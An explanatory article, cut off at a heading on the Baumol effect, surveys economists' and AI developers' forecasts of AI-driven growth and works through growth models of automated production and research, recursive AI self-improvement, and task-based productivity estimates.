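# How an AI-driven surge in economic growth would spread across sectors, and whether existing firms could adapt in time

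## What an intelligence explosion is, and how economists measure growth

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research, so that AI capability grows faster and faster. Economists want to know how such a period would affect total output and which industries would change first. Total output in rich countries normally grows by two or three percent a year. Several prominent AI developers expect growth of 10 to 30 percent a year or more. Most economists who have estimated AI's effect expect it to add at most one or two percentage points to annual growth, and a few expect less than a tenth of a point.

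The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* (History of Information) traces the later notion of a technological singularity to this paper. Economists use "singularity" more narrowly, to mean that output in a growth model becomes infinite at a finite date.

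Good described a feedback loop, a process whose output raises its own later input. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Good's argument covers only the design of machines, so even a very fast loop leaves open what happens to the supply of housing, hip operations or electricity.

### Capability is not output

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they think the explosion in AI capability has already begun, and point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution is an exceptional feat of reasoning, but so far it has added almost nothing to economic output. Theorems aren't sold, and any better pump or aircraft that follows from this one still has to be designed, tested, certified and manufactured. So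 although Moll and Imas expect the capability explosion to continue, they think economic growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

Part of the gap comes from delay. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise work by the economist Ben Jones, who finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence. The rest comes from the size of the occupation being automated. Software that can do everything a copywriter does replaces a whole occupation, but copywriters are only about 0.17 percent of the US workforce (AI Frontiers, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, 2026), so even perfect, free copy would barely raise national output.

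The US data so far fit this picture. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve Board economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) report that AI models are improving rapidly and adoption is growing fast, but that the effects on economy-wide productivity still look small.

### What economists count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year, so the flour in a loaf of bread is counted only as part of the loaf's price. Nominal GDP uses each year's prices, so inflation raises it, while real GDP holds prices fixed. If a country bakes 100 loaves at $2 each one year and 103 loaves at $2.20 each the next, its nominal output grows by 13 percent and its real output by 3 percent. Forecasts of AI-driven growth are usually about real GDP.

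GDP values goods and services by what people pay for them, so it can miss some of AI's benefits. In a chapter of Agrawal and colleagues' volume, Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue that the statistics miss free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. If AI tutoring is free and excellent, families are better off, but GDP may hardly rise. This could explain some of the disagreement between enthusiasts and statisticians, but not a gap between 1 percent and 30 percent.

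Output can grow because an economy uses more labour and more capital (machines, buildings, software), or because it gets more out of what it has. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and economists obtain its growth by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 2.4 percent, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 0.6 percent. If capital earns a third of national income and labour earns the rest, the added inputs explain 1.4 percentage points of output growth (1.0 from capital and 0.4 from labour). The remaining 1.0 point is TFP growth. Because it is a residual, it includes measurement error as well as better technology and management.

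Economists study automation by looking at tasks rather than whole firms or jobs. A task is a unit of work that either people or machines can do, such as transcribing an interview or fitting a tap. Occupations and sectors are bundles of tasks, so a forecaster can ask which parts of a nurse's work a machine could take over, instead of guessing whether the whole occupation will disappear.

The share of total spending that goes to what a sector sells determines the sector's weight in total growth. A sector that doubles its real output in a year adds about 5 percent to GDP if it accounts for 5 percent of spending, but only about half a percent if it accounts for half a percent. These shares change over time. *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, published in Understanding AI, gives the example of clothing. Nineteenth-century families owned one or two changes of clothes per person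 and bought more as prices fell, but once Americans had full closets, they spent a smaller share of their income on clothes as prices kept falling.

How shares move depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily one thing replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities used for each 1 percent change in their relative price. Flour and oven time are complements for a baker. If the price of flour halves, every loaf still needs the same time in the oven, so the baker uses the two in nearly the same proportions as before and the elasticity is close to zero. Cashiers and self-checkout machines are substitutes. When cashiers' wages rise, shops install more machines, and the elasticity is well above one.

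An elasticity of substitution of one separates inputs whose share of spending falls as they get cheaper from those whose share rises, because spending is price times quantity. If an input becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another, its share falls if buyers use only 4 percent more of it relative to the other, and rises if they use 20 percent more. An input that AI makes very cheap can therefore end up with nearly all of the spending or hardly any, and much of the argument about explosive growth depends on which happens.

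### Levels and rates

Growth rates are hard to judge by feel because they compound. Moll and Imas suggest starting with how much richer a country will be in 15 years. To become twice as rich in that time, a country must grow 4.7 percent a year, since the fifteenth root of 2 is 1.047. By the same calculation, becoming ten times as rich requires growth of 16.6 percent a year.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after 15 years (now = 1) | Output after 30 years (now = 1) |
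|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,620 |

Economists usually use "explosive growth" to mean the rate in the 30 percent row, about ten times the recent norm. In some models, the rate keeps rising past that level.

If output grows 2 percent a year for the first five years, it must grow 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double by year 15. AI could raise the level of output once or raise its growth rate permanently, and Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek worked through both cases in 2023. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and their work is 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, after which the boost ends. Growth stays higher afterwards only if AI also speeds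 up innovation, for which they allowed one extra percentage point a year.

### Who expects what

The high forecasts come mostly from people at or near AI companies, and Moll and Imas collected several of them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that annual growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to reckon with "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the remark. Moll and Imas read it as growth of 100 percent a year, although two doublings in a decade would need only 15 percent a year. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in October 2026 that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 in the extreme case of the company's own model, up from just over $30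 trillion now (Reuters, *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly*, 2026).

Some formal models give similar numbers, on strong assumptions. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) gathers published forecasts and the assumptions behind each. He lists growth of 18 percent a year from Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in a scenario where machines take over all tasks within 20 years. A model built by the research group Epoch AI yields 30 percent a year by 2035 on its default settings, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect growth that fast in the United States within ten years. These figures show how fast growth would be if the assumptions held, not whether they will hold.

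The low forecasts mostly come from multiplying a few fractions. Daron Acemoglu, the economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, starts from an estimate that AI could affect 20 percent of US tasks, and that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. On each, AI saves 27 percent of labour costs, and labour is a little over half of total cost, so TFP rises by about 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same method with somewhat larger inputs. It estimates that 42 percent of jobs are exposed, meaning AI could automate at least half of their activities, and projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035.

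Most other estimates fall in between. Cunningham records 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year from the OECD, the rich countries' policy organisation, about 0.7 to 1.3 points of productivity growth from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and 1.5 points of labour productivity growth from Goldman Sachs. These figures don't all measure the same quantity. The OECD's TFP range, for example, corresponds to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Converting between the measures doesn't come close to closing the gap with 30 percent.

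Cunningham concludes that forecasters disagree about how capable AI systems will become, not about the economics. The multiplication method holds the list of automatable tasks nearly fixed and leaves out new products and any effect of AI on research. Those assumptions are defensible for the AI of 2023, on which much of the task data is based, but weaker for systems that keep improving. In the explosive models, automation spreads until little or no work needs a person.

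### The March 2026 forecasting study

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested that claim with a survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The study was a project of the Forecasting Research Institute with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. The final sample consisted of 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 "superforecasters" with a proven record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

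Respondents first forecast the US economy as they expected it to go, then forecast it again for three levels of AI capability in 2030, called the slow, moderate and rapid cases. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work, research that took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The instructions stressed that the cases described capability and that adoption might lag. On average, economists gave the slow case a 39 percent chance, the moderate case 47 percent and the rapid case 14 percent.

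| Median forecast of annual US GDP growth | 2025–29, as expected | 2045–49, as expected | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent growth is a little above most official and private forecasts for the late 2020s, which cluster around 2 percent. In the rapid case, where they were told to assume that machines are better than people at most work, the median economist added about one percentage point. At 3.5 percent growth, output doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5 percent. No group's median was close to 10 percent. When asked why, economists most often said that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal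 computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips.

Karger and colleagues then broke down the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030. Disagreement over how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for 16 percent of it, and disagreement over which level would arrive accounted for 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest came from each forecaster's own uncertainty. This contradicts Cunningham, at least for economists. The finding may not apply to the wider debate, because the sample included few people who expect 30 percent growth, and the "rapid" level of AI may be less advanced than what they have in mind.

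There are other reasons to be cautious about the medians. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 completed the survey. The survey screen displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled their forecasts toward it. Medians also don't show how likely extreme outcomes are. Pooling the economists' answers for the rapid case gives a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4 percent a year in the late 2040s.

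The economist Moll has bet that US real GDP per person will not rise by 15 percent in any year through 2033, at odds of about four to one against such a rise, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). The bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count.

These numbers all describe the whole economy, which can grow modestly while one sector grows very fast. If a sector with 5 percent of spending grows by 30 percent in a year and everything else grows by 2.1 percent, GDP grows by 3.5 percent, the economists' median for rapid AI. Most firms would see a good year. Firms in the fast-growing sector would see their market double in under three years if that pace continued, and new competitors would enter to serve it. The effect on existing firms therefore depends on how evenly growth is spread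 across sectors and whether its timing leaves them room to adjust, as well as on the size of the surge.

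## How automating production and research could make growth explode

In growth models, automation can lead to explosive growth in two ways. In the first, machines replace workers in production, including the production of more machines, so the workforce can grow as fast as the economy can build machines. This requires machines that can do physical as well as cognitive work. In the second, machines replace researchers, so better technology increases the amount of research, which improves technology further. This could begin with an intelligence explosion inside a handful of AI companies.

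### Production: machines that make machines

A bakery that buys a second oven for each baker will bake more bread, but a tenth oven per baker adds almost nothing. The same is true of whole economies. Labour and capital are complements today, or at best on the borderline with substitutes, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Saving lets a country add machines but not workers, so each extra machine adds less. Rich countries have kept growing because new technology has made each worker more productive, by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

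If machines can do every task, the shortage of workers stops mattering, and output depends on capital alone:

Y = AK

Y is annual output, K is the stock of capital, and A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. Suppose people save and invest a share s of output, while a share δ of the capital stock wears out each year. Capital then grows by sAK − δK a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, which is also the growth rate of output as long as A stays the same:

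growth rate = sA − δ

In a typical rich country, the capital stock is worth roughly three years of output, which makes A one third. With saving of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, growth is then 6.7 − 5 = 1.7 percent a year, no faster than now. If capital produces its own value in a year, A is one and growth at the same rates of saving and depreciation is 15 percent. Growth of 30 percent requires an A of 1.75, which means a machine produces output worth its own cost in about seven months. Complete automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth unless the machines are also cheap relative to what they produce.

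In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones add steady technological progress, which raises A, to the fully automated economy. If A rises at a rate g, output grows at g + sA − δ, so the growth rate rises with A. The table starts with A at one third and uses the same saving and depreciation rates.

| Years after full automation | Growth if A rises 2% a year | Growth if A rises 10% a year |
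|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 22% |
| 20 | 6.9% | 50% |
| 30 | 9.1% | 121% |

Growth passes 30 percent after about 14 years in the right-hand column and about 81 years in the other. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite on any date. In their Type II explosion, a singularity, output becomes infinite in finite time.

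People might save less in response to such growth. But Trammell and Korinek show that, on standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, because the return on saving rises with A.

In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson built an early model of the transition, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) summarise in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments on both sides. In the model, intelligent machines are expensive at first and do only the tasks where they have the greatest advantage over people. As computers become cheaper, machines take over most jobs, and growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, roughly the rate at which computing capacity was improving. Growth rises this much because, once most workers are computers, a given budget buys a workforce that grows about as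 fast as computers improve. The 40 percent figure therefore assumes that computing keeps improving at that pace and that computers and robots can do most jobs.

Trammell and Korinek also conclude from this work that if a machine that can do all human work is possible at any price, steadily rising wages will eventually make it worth building, even if it never gets cheaper. Faster AI progress brings that date forward.

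Erdil and Besiroglu's own calculation leaves out technological progress. They find that for the workforce to expand fast enough to give 30 percent growth, a digital worker must cost at most $150,000 × s^(10/7) in hardware and electricity, where s is again the saving rate. To estimate the actual cost, they assume that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year, and that a dollar spent on AI hardware buys about 2 × 10^18 operations a year. A digital worker whose software is as efficient as a brain would then cost about $15,000, and a saving rate of 20 percent would be just high enough for 30 percent growth. Delays of a few years between investment and results lower the growth rate only a little.

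The result depends heavily on how much computing the brain does, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. If a digital worker needs ten times as much computing as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, it would cost $150,000, and people would have to save their entire income for growth to reach 30 percent. Cheaper chips would lower the cost.

Machines can't make more land, and growth also needs minerals and energy. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and they work through a case in which land earns 5 percent and capital the rest. In the long run, output then grows 20 times as fast as technology, compared with 1.5 times when capital earns a third of income, so technological progress of 1 percent a year would support growth of 20 percent. But with the saving, depreciation and initial capital stock used above, their equations give growth of 2.6 percent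 in the first year, and growth takes more than a century to reach 10 percent. For a surge within a decade or two, machines would need to become much more productive very quickly.

All these results also assume that machines do every task. If tasks are complements and people must still do some of them, those tasks become weak links and growth doesn't explode.

### Research: more researchers, harder problems

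Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates new technology to the effort spent on finding it. A common version comes from the economist Charles Jones:

new technology per year = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort, A is now the level of technology in general, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by only 74 percent. The exponent β is above zero and allows for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

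growth rate = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

If research effort R stays the same, growth slows as technology advances. Keeping growth steady requires ever more research, and technology then grows by λ/β percent for each 1 percent of growth in research effort. For US total factor productivity, Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for this ratio, from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that ratio, research effort must grow by about 3 percent a year to raise productivity by 1 percent a year. In the past, increasing research effort meant training more scientists and engineers, whose number can't outgrow the population forever.

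AI could remove that limit, because improving the software also expands the research workforce. Ord (2026) gives a short derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so research effort is C × A. Putting that in place of R gives:

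growth rate = c × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next, and efficiency reaches a singularity. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows even though the researchers are machines. The ratio λ/β, often called the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. With a return of two, doubling research effort makes the software four times as efficient, which is more than enough to double the effort again. With a return of one half, efficiency rises by only 41 percent, which is too little to double the effort again.

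Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If λ exceeds β by 0.3, the second doubling takes 9.7 months and the third 7.9, and infinitely many doublings fit into 5.3 years. If λ falls short of β by 0.3, the second doubling takes 14.8 months and the third 18.2. The two cases would be hard to tell apart in the first year.

The return to research seems to be much higher for AI software than for the US economy as a whole. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates, with central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The ranges are wide, and one for computer vision runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Most of the central values are above the threshold of one, but the estimates are too uncertain to confirm that the true returns are.

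Ord points out that A in this derivation measures efficiency, not intelligence. In the model, the number of researchers grows, but each is no cleverer than before. In practice, AI developers would also make the researchers cleverer, so the derivation may understate how fast capability could rise.

### Combining the two routes

The derivation holds computing power fixed, which is reasonable over a year or two, but over longer periods a growing economy can buy more of it. Aghion and colleagues study a case where capital does all the research while people still produce the goods. Better ideas raise output, higher output allows more investment in capital, and the added capital produces more ideas. Capital grows along with technology, much as the number of automated researchers grows with software efficiency, and the condition for a singularity is the same. If no research effort is duplicated,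 β must be below one.

For the economy as a whole, it probably isn't. If λ is one, a λ/β of 0.32 means β is about 3.1. That fits Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating research alone might not produce explosive growth, while automating production alone robustly makes growth much faster.

The requirement for explosive growth is easier to meet when machines do both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu combine the idea production function with an economy that runs on capital. If doubling capital raises output by a factor of 2^b, growth explodes when λ/β + b is greater than one. The US estimate of λ/β is 0.32, so b only has to exceed 0.68. Growth can therefore explode even if returns to research diminish steeply, because the growing capital stock contributes most of the required sum.

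Aghion and colleagues also show that a singularity doesn't always require full automation. They assume an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between tasks. If machines do a share p of production tasks and a share q of research tasks, and each 1 percent of better technology raises output by 1 percent, the condition simplifies to:

q ÷ [(1 − p) × β] > 1

If β is 3.1 and machines do the same share of tasks in production and research, growth explodes once that share reaches about 76 percent. But if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is even slightly below one, no share short of 100 percent is enough. Economists can't measure this elasticity for technologies that don't exist yet.

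Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They consider nine objections and find none decisive. The ones they take most seriously include regulation and inputs that are slow to expand, such as energy and land.

### Research sectors that feed one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026, NBER working paper 35155) divides research into sectors instead of treating all technology as one stock with a single idea production function. Each sector has its own idea production function and its own diminishing returns. Progress in one sector can also make research in another more productive, which creates the technological loop. For example, better AI software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more automated software researchers.

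Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips raises the number of discoveries per year by 0.7 percent in its own field and by 0.4 percent in the other. If only one technology improves, its growth slows, because it is 1 percent better but discoveries in its field come only 0.7 percent faster. If both improve by 1 percent, discoveries in each field come 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 percent faster, so growth in both accelerates.

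In the economic loop, more capable AI raises output or an AI company's revenue. This pays for more computing power and data, which make AI even more capable. The loop can operate before national output surges, because an AI company can reinvest its own revenue.

With many sectors, the 1.1 in the example generalises to the dominant eigenvalue of a square table, whose entries measure how strongly each technology or stock of equipment affects the growth of every other one. When everything improves in the right proportions, the eigenvalue is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises for each 1 percent improvement. Growth accelerates by itself if the eigenvalue is above one.

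Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the condition to AI and find that it depends on the sum of three channels. The first is the effect of better AI on AI research. The other two come from higher output, which buys more computing power and data for training new models, and more computing power for experiments and automated researchers. Growth accelerates if the sum is above one, even if each channel is below one.

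In one of Davidson and colleagues' simulations, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. The full automation of software research is an input to that simulation, so the six years don't include the time needed to achieve it. How long the rest takes depends on how fast technology is growing at the start and how far the feedback exceeds the threshold. In the simple model with one kind of technology, the relationship is exact:

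years to singularity = 1 ÷ (starting growth rate × excess of λ over β)

Researchers commonly estimate that AI software becomes about three times as efficient each year, a continuous growth rate of 1.1. Starting from that rate, a singularity would arrive in 18 years with an excess of 0.05, six years with 0.15, and three years with 0.3. With no excess, it would never arrive. These excesses differ by far less than the uncertainty in the published estimates, so "within six years" is better read as one possibility in a very wide range.

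There is some reason to doubt the 5 percent figure too. In Aghion and colleagues' equations, automating a small share of tasks gives a lasting boost to growth if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. If it is below one, the boost fades because the 95 percent of tasks that people still do soon limit growth.

Ord raises a different objection, to the use of continuous equations. An AI system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help build its successor, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't fall below four months, at most 18 generations fit into six years, and 18 finite improvements can't add up to infinity. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Generations lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, would all fit into two years,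 but the total time would be infinite if they lasted 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on.

This rules out reaching infinity but still allows a very steep rise. If each of the 18 generations doubled the efficiency of AI software, the software would be about 260,000 times as efficient after six years. Ord concludes that when the feedback is strong, the default outcome is growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity.

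### How close AI research is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback at AI companies as of September 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index, and that doubling research effort doubles efficiency. The feedback therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research productivity, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so for the feedback to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

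The actual gain seems to be smaller. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. At the start, studies hadn't established that AI made engineers any faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 percent per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but also that the gain per point is rising.

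Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and a survey of technical workers by the AI evaluation group METR gave estimates of only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. The 15 percent threshold depends on Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research inputs triple each year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. If total research inputs are growing faster than assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

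Tadepalli considers the long run and reaches a more open conclusion. He separates two kinds of progress that the simpler models merge. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Both must improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other. With efficiency gains alone, progress is still limited by the tasks that people do. If only capability improves, AI spreads the same computing power over more tasks, so each task gets less.

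Tadepalli estimates the returns to progress in capability and in efficiency, both of which must exceed one for an intelligence explosion. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent range for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceed one in 49 percent of draws. Tadepalli says this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress leads to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

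The estimate for capability may be too high. It builds on METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI model completes 50 percent of the time. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. That figure comes from the lengths of 96 software and research tasks in METR's test suite, but the work that is hardest to turn into a test is probably also the hardest to automate.

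The two papers are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues find that the feedback has so far been too weak to sustain itself, while Tadepalli finds that recent rates of progress, if they continue, may or may not eventually be enough.

### Computing power, experiments and human steps

Tadepalli's model omits the computing power used for experiments, which may be the tightest limit. AI researchers learn what works mainly by training models and comparing them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. A million automated researchers with no more chips than before couldn't test most of their ideas, and running the researchers would itself take chips away from experiments. Economists' estimates of how well extra researchers can substitute for experiments are inconclusive.

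Many past improvements also depended on growing computing power. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who trained older AI designs with and without individual innovations. Of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Most of the gain would not have appeared if computing power had stopped growing, which makes an intelligence explosion that relies on software alone less likely. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have concentrated on methods that work at large scale because they expected more computing power, and might have found others if they had needed to.

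Even a real acceleration could be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would only halve the total computing power needed. Some components can also improve only so much. For example, code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until AI has run out of improvements to the parts of the work it is good at.

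A spurt could also stay within AI research. An AI system can improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, without getting much better at running a warehouse or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software and mathematics would then advance very quickly while output in most sectors grew much as before.

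Tests of how much AI research AI models can do unaided give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but solve only a small share of complex debugging problems. Anthropic has compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

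Test problems differ from the everyday work of training models, so these results don't show how much of a whole research project AI could take over. That share matters because the steps left to people limit how fast the project can go. If AI did 80 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go five times as fast. Better AI wouldn't speed it up further until it could take over some of the remaining 20 percent.

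Outside AI companies, the remaining steps often involve laboratory work. A biologist who saves a day a week on reading and analysis still has to wait for cells to grow.

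## Why rapid progress in a few sectors raises total output by less

How much total output is held back by sectors where productivity grows slowly depends on how much people spend on them. For small improvements, a 1 percent rise in a sector's productivity raises productivity in the whole economy by 1 percent times the ratio of the sector's sales to GDP. Economists call this Hulten's theorem, after Charles Hulten, who set it out in 1978. They call the ratio a Domar weight, after Evsey Domar.

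Suppose a country produces $100 of final goods, and its trucking firms have sales of $5. If trucking becomes 1 percent more productive, it can move the same freight with 5 cents less labour, fuel and equipment. Those inputs can produce about 5 cents' worth of something else, so GDP rises by about 0.05 percent. This assumes prices are close to costs. Where firms charge much more than their costs, a sector's sales are a poorer guide to how much its progress raises GDP.

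Domar weights add up to more than one because some firms sell to other firms. If a miller sells $40 of flour to a baker, who sells $100 of bread, GDP is $100 and their weights are 0.4 and 1. When both become 1 percent more productive, total productivity rises by 1.4 percent, since the baker gets more bread from each sack of flour and each sack also costs less to make.

### One formula, very different forecasts

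Forecasters of AI's effects apply the same reasoning to tasks. They multiply the share of GDP that pays for labour on the tasks AI takes over by the cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu used this formula to forecast a gain of 0.7 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel used it too and got ten times as much.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs side by side. It also includes three scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which presents the Anthropic model behind Jack Clark's figure of $44 trillion.

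| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 30% | 45% | 80% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total gain in TFP | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
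| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

Korinek and colleagues measure savings on a logarithmic scale, so a saving of 80 percent means costs fall by 55 percent. Their full model gives slightly lower totals than multiplying the four inputs together.

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times Acemoglu's, which multiply to a factor of about ten. The largest difference is in how many tasks AI could affect. The modest scenario has nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu's forecast but reaches the same total in six years instead of ten.

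In the extreme scenario, TFP grows by an average of 2.1 percent a year, but GDP growth reaches 15 percent in 2030. The figures are compatible because growth speeds up over the period and TFP excludes output from added capital.

Anthropic made a similar calculation in November 2025 from conversations with its model Claude. Claude estimated, for example, that it saved 90 percent of the time on healthcare assistance tasks and 56 percent on hardware problems. From such estimates, the company calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. It later cut the figure by about half to allow for tasks that Claude fails at, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. On requests through its programming interface, Claude succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and at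 45 percent of those over five hours. Such corrections change these forecasts a lot because halving any one input halves the result.

The formula also keeps each task's weight fixed, which causes little error when costs fall by a quarter but a lot when they fall by 99 percent. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. If it became a hundred times as productive and kept that share of spending, output would rise by nearly 10 percent, but software that cheap would probably not keep its share.

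### The Baumol effect

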